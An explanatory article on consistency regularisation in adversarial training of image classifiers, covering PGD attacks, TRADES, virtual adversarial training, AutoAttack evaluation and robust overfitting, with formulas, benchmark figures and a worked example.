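# Consistency regularisation between clean and adversarially perturbed inputs

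## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and consistency penalties

Consistency regularisation between clean and adversarially perturbed inputs trains image classifiers to withstand deliberate tampering. A clean input is an image from the dataset, with at most ordinary cropping or flipping. During training, an algorithm produces a perturbed input by altering the clean image slightly, within a fixed limit, in a way that tends to make the current model misclassify it. The training loss includes a consistency penalty, which grows as the model's predictions for the two inputs move apart. The method is a form of adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs generated afresh against the current model. Many other defences failed once attackers adapted to them, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count adversarial training among the most effective.

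### From pixels to probabilities

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of activations from the layer before. The vector from an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, is the image's representation. A final linear layer turns the representation into logits, one score per class. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive values that sum to one. For example, if the classes are cat, dog and car, logits of 3.8, 1.4 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

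Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy. For an image whose true class is $y$, the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. If the image shows a cat and the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.90, the loss is $-\log 0.90$, or about 0.105. If an attack on this image changes the probabilities to 0.40 for "cat", 0.55 for "dog" and 0.05 for the third class, the predicted class becomes "dog" and the loss rises to about 0.916.

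Cross-entropy in this form compares a prediction with a label. To compare two predictions with each other, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. With the clean prediction as $p$ and the perturbed one as $q$, the cat example gives 0.557; swapping them gives 0.782. The first argument supplies the weights in the sum, so the first figure comes mainly from the fall in the probability of "cat" and the second from the rise in the probability of "dog". The cross-entropy between two distributions, $-\sum_k p_k\log q_k$, exceeds the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on $p$, so if $p$ is a fixed target, minimising either one trains the network in the same way.

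### How a small change flips the output

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known example of an adversarial attack, in which a network labels a picture "panda" and then, after a change too faint to notice, "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints it. The 2014 paper also gives a simple explanation of why such changes exist, using a linear score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average absolute size $m$. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ increases the values with positive weights and decreases those with negative weights. Each change raises the score, for a total of $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with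 $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.01$, the total is 0.96, enough to overturn a close decision.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. A defence that trains on altered inputs therefore has to use changes aimed at the model. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarially perturbed inputs. Training on images with random noise did not usefully reduce the error (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise), whereas training on adversarially perturbed inputs reduced it to 17.9%.

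What the attacker may do is the threat model. In its usual form the attacker knows the network's weights and may choose any perturbation $\delta$ from the set

$$\mathcal{S}=\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. The customary limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The limit is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and an imperfect one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people, too, failed to classify many of the perturbed images that defeated a leading robust network. Perfect accuracy under this threat model is probably out of reach for that reason alone.

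Real networks are not linear, but the attacker can still follow the gradient, which tells how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big).$$

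Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection, which moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to its nearest edge. The attack increases the loss, although it is called projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point within the limit of 8/255 and took seven steps of 2/255. A pixel that starts 3/255 above its clean value, and whose gradient stays positive, moves to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the projection reduces to 8/255.

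### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on a given image. The defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were near zero, no allowed attack could succeed.

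PGD only approximates the maximum. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the clean inputs with the perturbed ones, and makes an ordinary gradient update with the true labels. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to each update, which makes adversarial training slow. Experiments are needed to check whether the approximation is good enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do significantly better.

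From the beginning, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack needs to be stated because the result depends on it. The same adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

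### Why a short PGD run is not enough

An attack that fails on an image may have been too weak, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses of PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. A poorly chosen step size leaves the loss on a plateau. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that it is rounded to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This failure is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though perturbed inputs that fool the model exist. On one CIFAR-10 model, dividing all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes, was enough to make PGD effective again.

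Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user does not need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size; one increases the cross-entropy, and the other increases a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, by more than ten percentage points for thirteen, and it fell to zero in the worst cases. A model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture about PGD therefore held up tolerably for their own kind of training but badly for many later defences.

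Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that passes it can still fail against an attack designed for that defence. It is now widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 perturbation limit. The most robust had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy. Small networks are still much less robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports robust accuracy of about 50% for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network on which researchers test many training objectives. A new objective should therefore be compared with others on the same network, because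 using a larger model can easily improve robustness more than the objective does.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In ordinary deep learning, long training rarely hurts accuracy on test images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% against a ten-step PGD attack, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. When robust accuracy falls on test images but still rises on training images, the model is said to show robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found this on four datasets, most severely on ImageNet.

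A consistency penalty does not by itself prevent robust accuracy from falling as training continues. When Rice and colleagues retrained TRADES, whose objective includes such a penalty, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end. They also found that plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, matched nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over it. Some of those gains had come from comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's final one.

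Six years later, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, one that early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly relieve.

### Two ideas from semi-supervised learning

The min-max objective does not compare the clean prediction with the perturbed one. That comparison comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) passed each image through a network several times, randomly changing the image or which of the network's units were active, and penalised the squared differences between the resulting predictions. The reasoning is that small changes do not alter an image's class, and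 the penalty needs no label. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, it cut the test error from 5.44% to 0.76%. Virtual adversarial training follows the same principle but uses an adversarial change instead of a random one.

However, a network can satisfy the consistency penalty perfectly without learning to classify, by outputting the same probabilities for every image. Sajjadi and colleagues noted the danger of such trivial solutions and added a second loss that pushes each prediction towards a single class.

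The other borrowed idea is the pseudo-label, a label taken from a model's own prediction instead of from a human annotator. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee picked the class with the highest output for each unlabelled image and trained on it as if it were true. A wrong pseudo-label would reinforce the model's mistake, so later versions keep a pseudo-label only when the model is confident. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) includes an unlabelled image with predicted probabilities $q$ in the loss only if $\max(q)\ge\tau$, with the threshold $\tau$ set at 0.95. It combines the two ideas by taking the pseudo-label from a lightly altered image and training the model to predict that label for a heavily altered copy.

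### The general form of the loss

Put a perturbed input in the place of one of the two copies, and consistency becomes a defence. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, begin from a loss that, with slightly different symbols, covers most of the methods in use:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

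Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ the perturbed input, $f$ the network's output and CE the cross-entropy with the true label $y$. The first two terms are the classification loss, and they rule out the trivial solution of a constant output, which classifies badly. Many methods keep only one of these terms by setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to zero. The last term is the consistency penalty, and its weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between low classification loss and agreement between the outputs for $x$ and $x'$.

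A method built on this template requires four choices. The first is whether the attack that produces $x'$ raises the cross-entropy, as PGD normally does, or raises the disagreement $D$ directly. The second is how to measure disagreement. The measure can be a KL divergence between probabilities, a squared distance between logits, or a distance between representations, which is stricter because two different representations can lead to the same predicted class. The third is the target, which can be the full clean prediction, a pseudo-label drawn from it, or the output of a teacher, meaning a second model or a running average of the trained one. The fourth is whether gradients flow through both predictions or only one. If they flow through both, the network can reduce $D$ by improving the perturbed prediction or by degrading the clean one. A stop-gradient removes one of these options by treating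 one of the predictions as a constant.

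## Penalising disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known method of this kind. TRADES compares only the clean prediction with the true label. The perturbed input affects the loss only through the consistency penalty. It isn't obvious that a network trained this way should classify perturbed inputs correctly. The argument that it should starts from a way of dividing up the errors.

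### Natural error and boundary error

Suppose there are two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, and the network computes one score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted class. Inputs with $f(x)=0$ form the decision boundary. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the probability that a clean input receives the wrong sign. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the probability that at least one input within the perturbation limit of a clean input receives the wrong sign.

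A clean input lies within its own perturbation limit, so if the classifier gets it wrong, it counts towards the robust error whatever the attacker does. The rest of the robust error comes from clean inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that some allowed perturbation carries them across. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of this the boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$. The two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

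$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f)+\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f).$$

In terms of accuracy, the boundary error is the gap between clean accuracy and robust accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues show with a toy example that the two errors can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class switches after every interval of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the switches exactly has no natural error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ is wrong on half the inputs, and perturbations can't change its answer, so both its errors are 50%. The example is rather artificial because a shift of $\epsilon$ changes the true class, whereas researchers choose the limit on real images so that it normally does not.

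### An upper bound without the label

Training cannot minimise either error directly, because both count mistakes, and a small change in the weights usually leaves a count unchanged. It instead uses a surrogate loss $\phi$ that changes gradually with the weights. For a clean input this loss is $\phi(f(x)y)$, where $f(x)y$ is positive if $f(x)$ has the same sign as the label $y$. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(a)=\max(1-a,0)$.

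Zhang and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is never negative, that $\phi(0)\ge 1$, and that $\phi$ is classification-calibrated. The last condition concerns inputs for which one class is more probable than the other. Even the best score with the wrong sign must then have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^{*}_{\mathrm{nat}}\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^{*}_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(\lambda f(X)f(X')\big).$$

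Here $\mathcal{R}^{*}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach, $\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the expected surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $\mathcal{R}^{*}_\phi$ is its minimum. The function $\psi$ depends only on $\phi$ and converts excess loss into excess error; for the hinge loss it is simply $\psi(\theta)=\theta$. The bound holds for any data distribution, any score function and any positive $\lambda$. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ where $\lambda$ stands here.)

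The left-hand side equals the excess natural error plus the boundary error, by the split above. An older theorem on calibrated losses, by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, bounds the excess natural error by the first term on the right. To bound the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues drop the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which can only make the probability larger. This leaves the probability that $f(X')$ has a different sign from $f(X)$ for some allowed $X'$, so that $f(X)f(X')$ is negative. For each input, this event contributes 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and $\phi(\lambda f(X)f(X'))$ is at least as large in both cases. For example, with the hinge loss and $\lambda=1$, scores of 2 and $-0.5$ give $\phi(-1)=2$, which is greater than 1.

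The proof drops the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which removes the label and gives the consistency penalty. The penalty therefore also covers images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. These images have no boundary error to reduce, and making the clean and perturbed predictions agree means repeating the mistake. MART, a later objective, treats such images differently.

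Zhang and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that for any level of excess error, some distribution, classifier and $\lambda$ make its two sides almost equal. This is weaker support for the penalty than it may seem, because the distribution in their proof has only two points and the classifier predicts $-1$ on both. All of the classifier's excess error is therefore natural error, and the penalty term approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows. When they tested the bound on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides differed by only 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

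### From the bound to the trained loss

Several substitutions turn the bound into a loss for ten or more classes. Zhang and colleagues leave out $\psi^{-1}$ and rely on the choice of $\lambda$ to make up for it. They replace the product of two scores with a loss between two predicted distributions, and move $\lambda$ in front of that loss. PGD then approximates the maximum. In *SORA* (2026), which uses TRADES as a baseline, the result reads, with the weight written as $\lambda$:

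$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

After these substitutions, the loss is no longer guaranteed to bound the robust error. The theory gives a reason to try the penalty, but whether it works has to be tested experimentally.

*Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (2022) rewrites both terms as KL divergences, giving the loss $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,f(x))+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$. The first term penalises disagreement between the clean prediction and the label, and the second penalises disagreement between the perturbed and clean predictions. Plain adversarial training uses only $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,f(x'))$, which compares the perturbed prediction directly with the label.

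Zhang and colleagues name cross-entropy as the loss between the two predictions. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are interchangeable only when the target is fixed, but in TRADES gradients also flow through the clean prediction, which serves as the target. Minimising cross-entropy therefore also encourages confident predictions on clean images.

### The algorithm

For each batch of images, TRADES does the following:

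1. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value of the clean input.
2. Starting from this shifted image, it runs PGD to increase the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the perturbed one.
3. It computes the clean cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence at the perturbed input, and updates the weights to reduce the sum.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used batches of 128 images and ten PGD steps of size 0.007, with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

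The attack could not start without the noise in the first step. The function it maximises has its minimum at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero, and so is its sign. Without the noise, PGD would return the clean image unchanged and the penalty would stay at zero throughout training.

The chain rule gives the same result. Let $p$ be the clean probabilities, $q$ the perturbed probabilities and $J$ the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels at $x'$. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to $x'$ is $J^{\top}(q-p)$, which is zero when $q=p$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is $J^{\top}(q-y)$, where $y$ is the one-hot label vector. This gradient is usually nonzero at the clean image, so ordinary PGD can start there.

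A small distance away from the clean image, the divergence follows a simple formula. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, derive it from a second-order Taylor expansion:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad F=\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_x\log p_k)(\nabla_x\log p_k)^{\top}.$$

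The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the input moves in each direction. The gradient of this expression is $F\delta$, which is zero at $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$. Noise of 0.001 therefore produces only a tiny gradient, but PGD can still use it because it takes only the sign of the gradient.

### A worked example

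Suppose a network predicts $p=(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ for a clean image whose true class is the first, and PGD finds a perturbed input with the prediction $q=(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.1)$. The attack has changed the predicted class. The clean cross-entropy is $-\log 0.7=0.357$, and the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one is

$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1}=0.392-0.183+0=0.208.$$

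With a weight of 6, the total loss is $0.357+6\times 0.208=1.608$, and the penalty accounts for 78% of it. In the other order the divergence is

$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.7}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.2}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1}=-0.224+0.458+0=0.234,$$

which would raise the total to 1.762.

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbed logits is $q-p=(-0.3,\,0.3,\,0)$. Gradient descent therefore raises the first logit, lowers the second and leaves the third alone, and it stops when the perturbed prediction reaches $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. In plain adversarial training, the gradient is $q-y=(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1)$, which reaches zero only when the first class has probability 1. TRADES therefore requires less confidence on perturbed images when the clean prediction is itself uncertain.

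The balance between the two terms shifts during training. An untrained network assigns about 0.1 to each of ten classes whatever the image is, so the clean cross-entropy starts near 2.30 and the KL divergence near zero. The penalty matters only once the network has learned to make predictions that an attack can change. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES loss in the first epochs.

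### What the weight buys

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different penalty weights and measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. The table shows results for six of the ten weights, with boundary error calculated as the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
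| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

As the weight increases from its lowest value to its highest, the boundary error falls by 33.7 percentage points and the natural error rises by 9.6, for a net gain of 24.1 points in robust accuracy. Most of this gain comes at low weights. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gains about 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Between 4 and 5, it loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, which is about as large as the spread that Zhang and colleagues report between runs. On handwritten digits, an easier task, increasing the weight over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

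A larger network benefited more from a high weight. On the wide network used by Mądry and colleagues, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%. Plain adversarial training had 47.0% robust and 87.3% clean accuracy in the same comparison. An attack with 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20 reduced the 56.6% only to 56.4%, so the shorter attack had not simply stopped too soon. More steps don't rule out gradient masking, however, which TRADES can produce when its training becomes unstable. An entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which received about 2,000 submissions.

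Rice and colleagues found a year later that TRADES's lead of almost ten points over plain adversarial training was partly due to when training stopped. Seven years after TRADES was published, *SORA* still runs it with the same settings, ten PGD steps and a weight of 6.

### Why random noise is not enough

Before TRADES, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) also combined a clean classification loss with a penalty on disagreement. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, they used almost the same loss as TRADES, but made the altered copy by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. They wanted networks to cope with ordinary damage to images from compression, resizing and cropping. On ImageNet photographs with heavy JPEG compression, stability training raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.9% without changing accuracy on the original photographs. Laermann, Samek and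 Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later found that stability training protected against a broader range of distortions than adding distorted images to the training data.

Stability training is almost useless against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same wide network, batch size and learning rate as TRADES. Clean accuracy was 94.6%, close to that of an ordinary network, but robust accuracy was 0.15%, compared with 56.6% for TRADES. Both methods penalise differences between the predictions for a clean input and an altered copy, so how they make the copy must account for nearly all of that gap.

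The Fisher matrix explains why the difference is so large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise can move it in 3,072 independent directions. With ten classes, at most nine independent directions affect the penalty to second order, because $F$ is built from ten gradients that satisfy $\sum_k p_k\nabla_x\log p_k=0$. Random noise is spread evenly over all the directions, so on average its penalty is at most $9/3072$, or about 0.3%, of the penalty for the worst perturbation of the same length. This calculation holds only for small perturbations, but it suggests that a network can have a very low penalty under random noise even if its decision boundary is close to every image.

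### Finding the perturbation without a label

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had replaced the random perturbation with an adversarial one four years before TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, then developed the method further. They were mainly after better accuracy on clean images in semi-supervised learning, where an attack on the cross-entropy is impossible for most images. So they used the network's current prediction as a "virtual" label and looked for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from it:

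$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+r)\big).$$

Here the limit applies to the Euclidean length $\|r\|_2$ of the whole perturbation instead of to each pixel.

The gradient at $r=0$ is zero, as in TRADES, but Miyato and colleagues dealt with it differently. For small $r$ the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^{\top}Fr$, and the vector of length $\epsilon$ that maximises this points along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is stretched. Computing the eigenvectors of a matrix with 3,072 rows for every image would take far too long. Power iteration avoids this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $F$, which turns the vector towards the direction that $F$ stretches most. If $F$ stretches one direction by 10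 and another by 1, a vector halfway between them is within 6 degrees of the first direction after one multiplication.

Even the multiplication can be done without computing $F$, because the gradient of the divergence at a tiny shift $\xi d$ is approximately $\xi Fd$. One gradient computation therefore gives the direction of $Fd$. The procedure draws a random direction $d$, computes the gradient at $x+\xi d$ with $\xi=10^{-6}$, rescales it to length $\epsilon$ and adds it to the image. The penalty is the KL divergence between the clean prediction, held fixed, and the prediction for the new image. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, one multiplication was enough, giving a test error of 14.18%, compared with 14.19% after two and 14.25% after four.

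Miyato and colleagues also ran the method without the multiplication, which leaves a random perturbation of the same kind of length. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the test error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with adversarial ones. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a small network, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%, respectively. These are errors on clean images, so adversarial perturbations gave better results even without an attacker.

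Perturbing inputs in the most sensitive direction seems to help in itself, not just because random perturbations make the training gradients noisier. On the digits, the noise with random perturbations was up to three times as large. Miyato and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients over nine random perturbations per update, which cuts the noise by a factor of three, and chose the best penalty weight for the random version, but it still did worse.

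Virtual adversarial training did not already provide what TRADES provides. Its networks made far fewer errors on virtual adversarial perturbations than ordinary networks did, but those perturbations come from a single step, and an attacker can take many. The single step also relies on an approximation that is valid only close to the clean image. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, try to remove this restriction by perturbing the input of an image generator. In practice, Miyato and colleagues went well outside the region where the approximation is valid. On CIFAR-10, the value of $\epsilon$ with the best validation accuracy produced images that they describe as "on the verge of total corruption". TRADES does not depend on the approximation because it recomputes the gradient at each of its ten steps.

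### Which loss the attack should increase

TRADES searches for a perturbation that increases the same KL divergence it penalises, whereas ordinary PGD increases the cross-entropy with the true label. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes TRADES as seeking the input whose prediction differs most from the clean one, and PGD as seeking the most adversarial input. These can be different inputs. In the worked example, the perturbed prediction $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.1)$ has a cross-entropy of 0.916 and a KL divergence of 0.208. Suppose another allowed perturbation gives $(0.45,\,0.53,\,0.02)$. Its cross-entropy is lower, at 0.799, but its KL divergence is higher, at 0.275, mainly because the third class has lost most of its probability. Of these two, ordinary PGD would select the first and TRADES the second.

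An attack that ignores the label may raise the probability of the true class instead of lowering it. The quadratic form $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$ has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, even when one lowers this probability and the other raises it. When the clean prediction is wrong, the perturbation that changes it most may well correct it.

Wei and colleagues are concerned about perturbations that increase the cross-entropy without changing the predicted class, so their first attack maximises the sum $\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)+\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'))$. Their second attack takes one step along the signs of the leading eigenvector of $F$. They compute this eigenvector exactly from a matrix with one row per class (ten for CIFAR-10), whereas Miyato and colleagues approximate it. For both attacks, they train the weights with plain cross-entropy on clean and perturbed inputs, so the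 training loss contains no consistency penalty and the divergence is used only to build the attack.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report an accuracy under AutoAttack of 62.4% with cross-entropy alone, 64.9% with KL alone and 70.2% with the sum. The eigenvector attack gave 70.5%. These figures are much higher than the usual 50% or so for this network because they ran AutoAttack with a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, not 8/255 per pixel. The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of attack, because the KL-only result is from TRADES, which also updates the weights with a different loss. A fair test would keep the training loss fixed and change only what PGD maximises.

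One of their side results fits poorly with the theory that penalising the KL divergence flattens the prediction around each image. If it does, the largest eigenvalue of $F$ should be small in a network trained with TRADES, but its median was 0.301, about twice the 0.144 of plain adversarial training. However, the eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of flatness, since it also shrinks when a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and TRADES allows uncertain predictions. It also describes only the area immediately around the clean image, while TRADES trains on inputs further away.

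### How to measure the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues allow either order of the two predictions in the penalty, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes TRADES with the perturbed prediction first. The order hardly matters for small differences, because both versions have the same quadratic approximation, but it does matter when the attack succeeds completely. If the perturbed prediction in the worked example were $(0.01,\,0.98,\,0.01)$, the divergence would be 2.89 with the clean prediction first and 1.49 with the perturbed one first. The usual order therefore gives the larger penalty when an attack pushes the probability of the class favoured by the clean prediction close to zero, although it gave the smaller penalty for the weaker attack above.

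Squared error between the probabilities is a simpler choice. In the worked example it is $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$, and it can never exceed 2, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replaces the KL divergence with squared error in both TRADES and plain adversarial training, and reports better clean accuracy, better robust accuracy or both, without extra computation. Distances without the square worked poorly in the same experiments. The choice of divergence in TRADES can therefore be improved, and the theory does not determine which to use because it covers a whole family of surrogate losses. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) also lists variants that compare inner-layer features or match the perturbed output to that of a separate network trained on clean images.

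Adversarial logit pairing applies the penalty one step earlier, before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added it to cross-entropy on both clean and perturbed inputs. For a batch of $m$ images, with $z$ for the logits, the loss is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big\|z(x_i)-z(x'_i)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

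up to constant factors. The attack is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, so unlike TRADES it does not maximise the quantity that the penalty measures. Kannan and colleagues used weights of 0.5 to 1 on small images and saw no benefit above 2. Their reason for pairing was that a label only assigns both inputs to the same class. It carries no information that the perturbed image is more like its own clean version than like any other picture of a cat.

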